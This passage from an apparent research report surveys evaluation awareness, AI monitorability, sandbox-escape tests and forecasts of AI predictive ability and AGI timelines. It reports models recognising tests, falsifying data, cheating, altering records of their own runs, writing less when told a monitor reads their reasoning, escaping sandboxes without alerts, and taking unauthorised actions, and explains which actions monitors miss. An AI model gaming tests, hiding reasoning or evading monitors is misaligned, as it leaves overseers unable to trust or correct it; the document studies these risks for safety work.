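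The same accuracy would produce many false alarms in deployment. More than half of the records came from tests, but tests may be a tiny share of what a deployed model does. If one task in 1,000 were a test, a model that was right 81% of the time on both tests and real tasks would be wrong in more than 99% of the cases it labelled as tests.

Asking a model whether it is being tested also has weaknesses. The question may give the model the idea of a test, and the model may not answer honestly. The models in *EvalDetectBench* judged finished records, whereas a model in the middle of a task has seen less and has not been asked. The wording also matters, because questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another, so Li and colleagues chose up to five questions for each model.

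Some of what looks like recognition may be a reaction to writing style. Li and colleagues had six models judge how much records of real use looked like tests, and all six rated the records written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. The identity of the model that wrote a record explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, when it should have explained none.

Researchers look for internal signals by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. A probe can detect awareness that a model never mentions, but it can also detect any other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as their format. A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Li and colleagues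 cite experiments that address this problem, in which altering awareness-related activations changed how models behaved in safety tests.

The measures don't always agree. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which the internal signal of evaluation awareness was only weakly or inconsistently related to what models wrote, and argues that this awareness isn't a single variable.

All three methods measure whether a model can recognise a test from the wording of text it has already been given, which doesn't require forecasting.

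### Rates in recent models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage. In 41.1% of samples, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned that the model was being tested, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

Such rates of evaluation awareness make good behaviour hard to interpret. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because of this awareness and because it had only three days for testing.

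GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026. In the overview of its system card, OpenAI reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra but gives no rate. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the overview point by point.

In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). This is the highest published figure, but it doesn't show that Mythos is twice as aware as Astra, because the tests were different and considering a possibility is not the same as concluding that it is true. A model that raised the question in every task would score 100% even if it couldn't tell tests from real tasks.

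Evaluation awareness can grow quickly during training. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20% to 80%. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the US level within a few months.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

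A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect from models that game them.

The paper's explanation is that models often guess a test's purpose incorrectly. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated an incorrect purpose. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

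*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a test that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the test was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding reasonably well, despite an apparent contradiction, because the added line also hinted at the test's purpose. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment.

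Models can also be dangerous when they wrongly conclude that they are being tested. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, in earlier security incidents, models from other developers took unauthorised actions after wrongly stating that parts of their environment were simulated. A model that was worse at inventing reasons to think it was being tested would have been safer in these cases.

### Knowing what an overseer can see

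Schoen and Nitishinskaya provide the most direct evidence on whether models can recognise observation. They found that o3 reasoned more and more about oversight and grading during part of its capability training, in tests of both ability and alignment. Its written reasoning included guesses about "hidden tests" and whether anybody could check its answers. The model also used odd words such as "watchers" for whatever might be observing it.

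Guesses like these can be wrong and still count as metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured how often the model reasoned about oversight, not how accurate that reasoning was. In real use, they confirmed such reasoning in only about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT responses. In none of the confirmed cases did the model show awareness of the environment it was actually running in.

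Later models may better understand how they are observed. The trade news site Forkast reports that AISI saw evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol anticipated how an overseer might monitor it and responded in more sophisticated ways than GPT-5.5. According to 凤凰网科技, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one run that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own runs, so they almost certainly knew the records existed, but their written reasoning revealed the attempts.

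Other results show only what models do when they are told about the monitoring. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling GPT-6 Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning led it to write disproportionately little. The model was using information it had been given about an overseer. In games against adaptive opponents, models also found it easier to use given information than to infer it.

### The UK AI Security Institute's two assessments

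In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute concluded from 25 expert interviews and a literature review that existing oversight techniques largely work well for today's systems. It added that these techniques rely on properties that may not last, including reasoning in text, interpretable internal representations and a limited ability to game evaluations. It identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, and warned that some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of these properties.

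By December, AISI had measurements of monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

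One of these properties is models' need to write their reasoning down. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

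AISI also instructed models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

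These escapes don't show that Mythos predicted what the monitor would notice. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, so the ones it missed may have relied mostly on actions that looked ordinary. To measure prediction, AISI would have to ask the model beforehand which actions would set off an alert, then compare its answers with the alerts. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

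### Predicting when a check will come

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which doesn't help it predict when an overseer will next check its work. There appears to be no published test of whether AI models can make such predictions, in which a model states the probability that an overseer will inspect a given task and researchers compare its forecasts with the inspections that follow.

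The closest evidence comes from the employer-and-employee inspection game, where the opponent was a simple program, and from o3's remarks about hidden tests. Those remarks are about whether a check exists, and nobody scored them for accuracy.

Predicting when a check will happen matters less if one always happens. OpenAI now runs an automated monitor on all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use, both inside the company and for customers, so the model can't find an unmonitored moment by forecasting. It could still try to predict whether the monitor will raise an alert and what the people who receive the alert will do.

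### What safety frameworks count

Developers' safety frameworks set levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In November, OpenAI judged under its Preparedness Framework that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity and the "High" level in two other categories, biological and chemical capabilities and AI self-improvement, as quoted by Mowshowitz. None of the three categories is about recognising tests or predicting checks.

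In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI promises not to accept further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. OpenAI doesn't specify the limit in the card.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, since revised, came closer. It described a level at which a model has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, Google could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. At a higher level, Google could not rule this out even if the model's outputs were monitored. A model that could forecast inspections might well reach these levels sooner, but the definitions don't include forecasting or set a threshold for its accuracy.

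## Forecasts of when stronger predictive ability will arrive

World events are the only area where researchers have measured AI models' predictive ability for long enough to project it forward. Estimates of when models will gain the other abilities they would need to plan around an overseer rely on forecasts of general AI progress, most of which have recently predicted slower progress than occurred.

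### The ForecastBench projection

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues estimated that the Brier score of the best language models on ForecastBench was falling by about 0.016 a year. GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, had scored 0.131. GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 nearly two years later, and superforecasters were at 0.081. A linear extrapolation assumes that the yearly gain stays the same, so the time needed to close the gap is

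$$\frac{0.101-0.081}{0.016} = 1.25 \text{ years}.$$

That gives early 2027, counting from October 2025. The fitted trend line, which doesn't have to pass through the latest score, reaches the superforecasters' level in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. A few months later, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and also projected November 2026.

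The Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity in July 2026, four months before the projected date and well inside the projection's interval, although Good Judgment disputes the comparison. The projection succeeded partly because the system that led in July had a full scaffold, whereas the models in the October trend used basic prompts and had no access to news. In November, Alexander expected general models to match top human forecasters by the end of the year. If he is right, the projected date was also close for the kind of model the projection described.

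Most people expected the milestone later. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Beating the score is harder than matching it, so these forecasts may still prove accurate. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes one participant who expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard" for AI. Another thought some system would eventually beat the score by chance because so many are tested.

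Linear extrapolation would have given a poor forecast for the other long series, Metaculus's contest between professionals and bots. A line through the bots' first four scores in Wilson's results falls by about 3.5 points a quarter and would have put them at roughly −30 by spring 2026, but they scored −1.25. The early decline may have been mostly noise, since each of the four scores had a margin of error of about nine to eleven points.

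### Why the trend says little beyond parity

Extended past parity, the ForecastBench line reaches a Brier score of zero after about five more years. A forecaster with that score would be certain about every riot, vote and share price, and always right. The line has to flatten before then, because part of the score comes from the events themselves. If an event has a chance $p$ of happening, given everything a forecaster could find out, and the forecast is $f$, the expected score is

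$$(f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Better forecasting shrinks only the first term. For an event with a 90% chance, even a perfect forecaster averages 0.09.

Nobody knows the floor for ForecastBench as a whole. If the best possible forecasts were all 5% or 95%, the floor would be 0.0475, and AI systems improving by 0.016 a year would reach it about two years after parity. If the floor were 0.07, they would reach it eight months after parity. Dominus found no forecaster that clearly beat the market prices supplied with the questions. This could mean that the prices already score near the floor, or that the systems rely on the prices too heavily to beat them.

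An overseer can limit how accurately its checks can be predicted. If it inspects a secret random 10% of tasks, no forecaster can achieve an average Brier score below 0.09, where lower is better. If it inspects every tenth task in order, a forecaster that learns the pattern can score zero. In the earlier inspection example, an improvement from 0.090 to 0.075 was enough to undo deterrence. Scores on ForecastBench improve by about that much in a year, but a model can improve that much at predicting checks only if something it observes is related to their timing.

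### The record of forecasts about AI

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were also too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These are some of the misses:

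| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
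| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts on the first two measures were higher than most people's.

Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who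 predicted this, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Problem.

Some abilities improve substantially in less time than it takes to organise a survey. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

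### Why the forecasts missed

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also underestimated how quickly benchmark scores rise when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months, someone who expects two more points every six months will forecast that it will be 10% two years after the first score. If the score keeps doubling, it will be 32% by then.

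But a forecast that allows for a faster trend can still be too low. In January 2026, the best model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert about five hours. Ajeya Cotra forecast that this task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised her estimate in case progress had sped up. Within two months, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already considered her forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, however, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

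Some experts told Alexander that there is no special problem with forecasting AI. The misses are not independent, which supports this view. Suppose a forecaster gives ranges for ten measures of AI progress, and each measure has a 10% chance of ending above its range. The chance of all ten doing so would be one in ten billion if the measures were unrelated, but it could be close to 10% if they all depend on how fast companies improve their models. It also supports this view that three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges.

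A shared cause explains several misses at one time better than the same error year after year, because forecasters could have adjusted. The institute's expert panel had a chance to adjust in the spring of 2026. Between 20 April and 11 May, the panel's experts, superforecasters and public participants forecast the length of software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

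### Forecasts that were too fast

Not every forecast has underestimated the pace of change. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within about three years, included many measurable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, calculated that actual progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output yet.

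Benchmarks may exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared an extrapolation of METR's trend with data on how AI performs on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The gap was widening because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied.

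Extrapolation works less well outside technology. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo. Its technical forecasts mostly held up, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then become agents, but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. A forecast of how well future models will predict an overseer depends on both kinds of change, because laws and company policies will affect how overseers check those models.

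### When experts expect more general abilities

An AI system that could do nearly all the intellectual work that professionals do would presumably be good at most kinds of prediction, so forecasts of when such systems will arrive give a rough idea of when stronger predictive ability might. Some predictive abilities can arrive much sooner, as the ability to forecast world events did.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists.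 Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. This implies an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The leaders of Google DeepMind expect AGI much sooner. In October 2026, *The Free Press Journal* reported in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis expected AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. On 25 November, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

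The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that this forecast relies on evidence about AI speeding up AI research. Other fields may need data that AI companies can't easily collect, so a superhuman AI researcher might not quickly lead to expertise in everything else. Records of how organisations inspect their AI models could be such data, since most are private.

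Forecasters disagree partly because they use different definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even when the definition stays the same, framing the question differently can move answers by ten to 15 years. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training looking at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Few long-range forecasts have reached their target dates, so there is little evidence about which forecasters to trust. The institute's panel also answered before the mathematical results of the autumn, and its members may now expect earlier dates.

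### Tests meant to give early warning

Because the dates are so uncertain, developers want tests that give early warning of dangerous abilities. They usually test for precursors, which are simpler abilities that the dangerous ones seem to require. In *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025), Apollo Research checked whether this approach had worked for two of its own sets of tests.

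The precursor tests, from May 2024, covered reasoning about oneself and about what others know. In one task, a doctor's email reveals a baby's sex, and the model has to use it to order items for a party without spoiling the surprise for the user. The second set of tests, from December 2024, measured scheming directly by giving models goals that conflicted with those of their developers or users. Apollo ran 22 models 100 times on every task, at three levels of difficulty.

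The precursor scores predicted the scheming scores with low to medium power. The easy versions of the precursor tests were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were uninformative or misleading. To use the precursor tests as an alarm, Apollo looked for a pair of thresholds such that no model below the first on the precursor tests would exceed the second on the scheming tests. The pairs that worked were often almost trivial, such as a low threshold for the precursors and 0.85 for scheming.

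Apollo thinks the hard precursor tasks failed because many depended on a single unexpected insight. In one, the model had to notice that a filter was changing its output, and even very capable models often didn't check. The scheming tests measured willingness as well as ability. General capability correlated strongly with the precursor scores (0.82) but less with the scheming scores (0.41, not statistically significant). Apollo calls the analysis less rigorous than a published paper and warns against broad conclusions, but considers this level of reliability clearly too low for high-stakes decisions. It recommends measuring the ability of interest directly wherever possible.

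That advice applies to forecasting overseers too. Nobody has tested whether a high score on ForecastBench is an early sign of skill at predicting inspections. The games against adaptive opponents give some reason to doubt it, because models that played well often forecast badly.

### Abilities without a trend line

The ForecastBench projection gave about nine months' notice of parity. The institute could make this projection because it had scored successive models in a comparable way for long enough to fit a line. Nobody has a similar series of scores for most of the abilities involved in planning around an overseer. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s, and they recommend frequent measurement and concrete triggers for revising plans.

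No one has published a measurement of how well AI models predict when a check will come, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Researchers have tested predictions of adaptive opponents several times, but with different games, opponents and scores, so the results can't show a rate of improvement. The same is true of predictions of individual people. Studies of numerical series and traffic have fitted curves relating error to model size, history or computation, but turning these curves into dates requires a forecast of how much of these resources developers will use. Researchers have measured rates of evaluation awareness for successive models, though many of the rates come from different tests.

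Conditional forecasting, or predicting what follows from an action, may be the next ability to have a measured trend. Alexander expects results from the institute's new test within a few months. If that test is similar enough to the one from about late 2025, comparing their results will give a first estimate of how fast models are improving.
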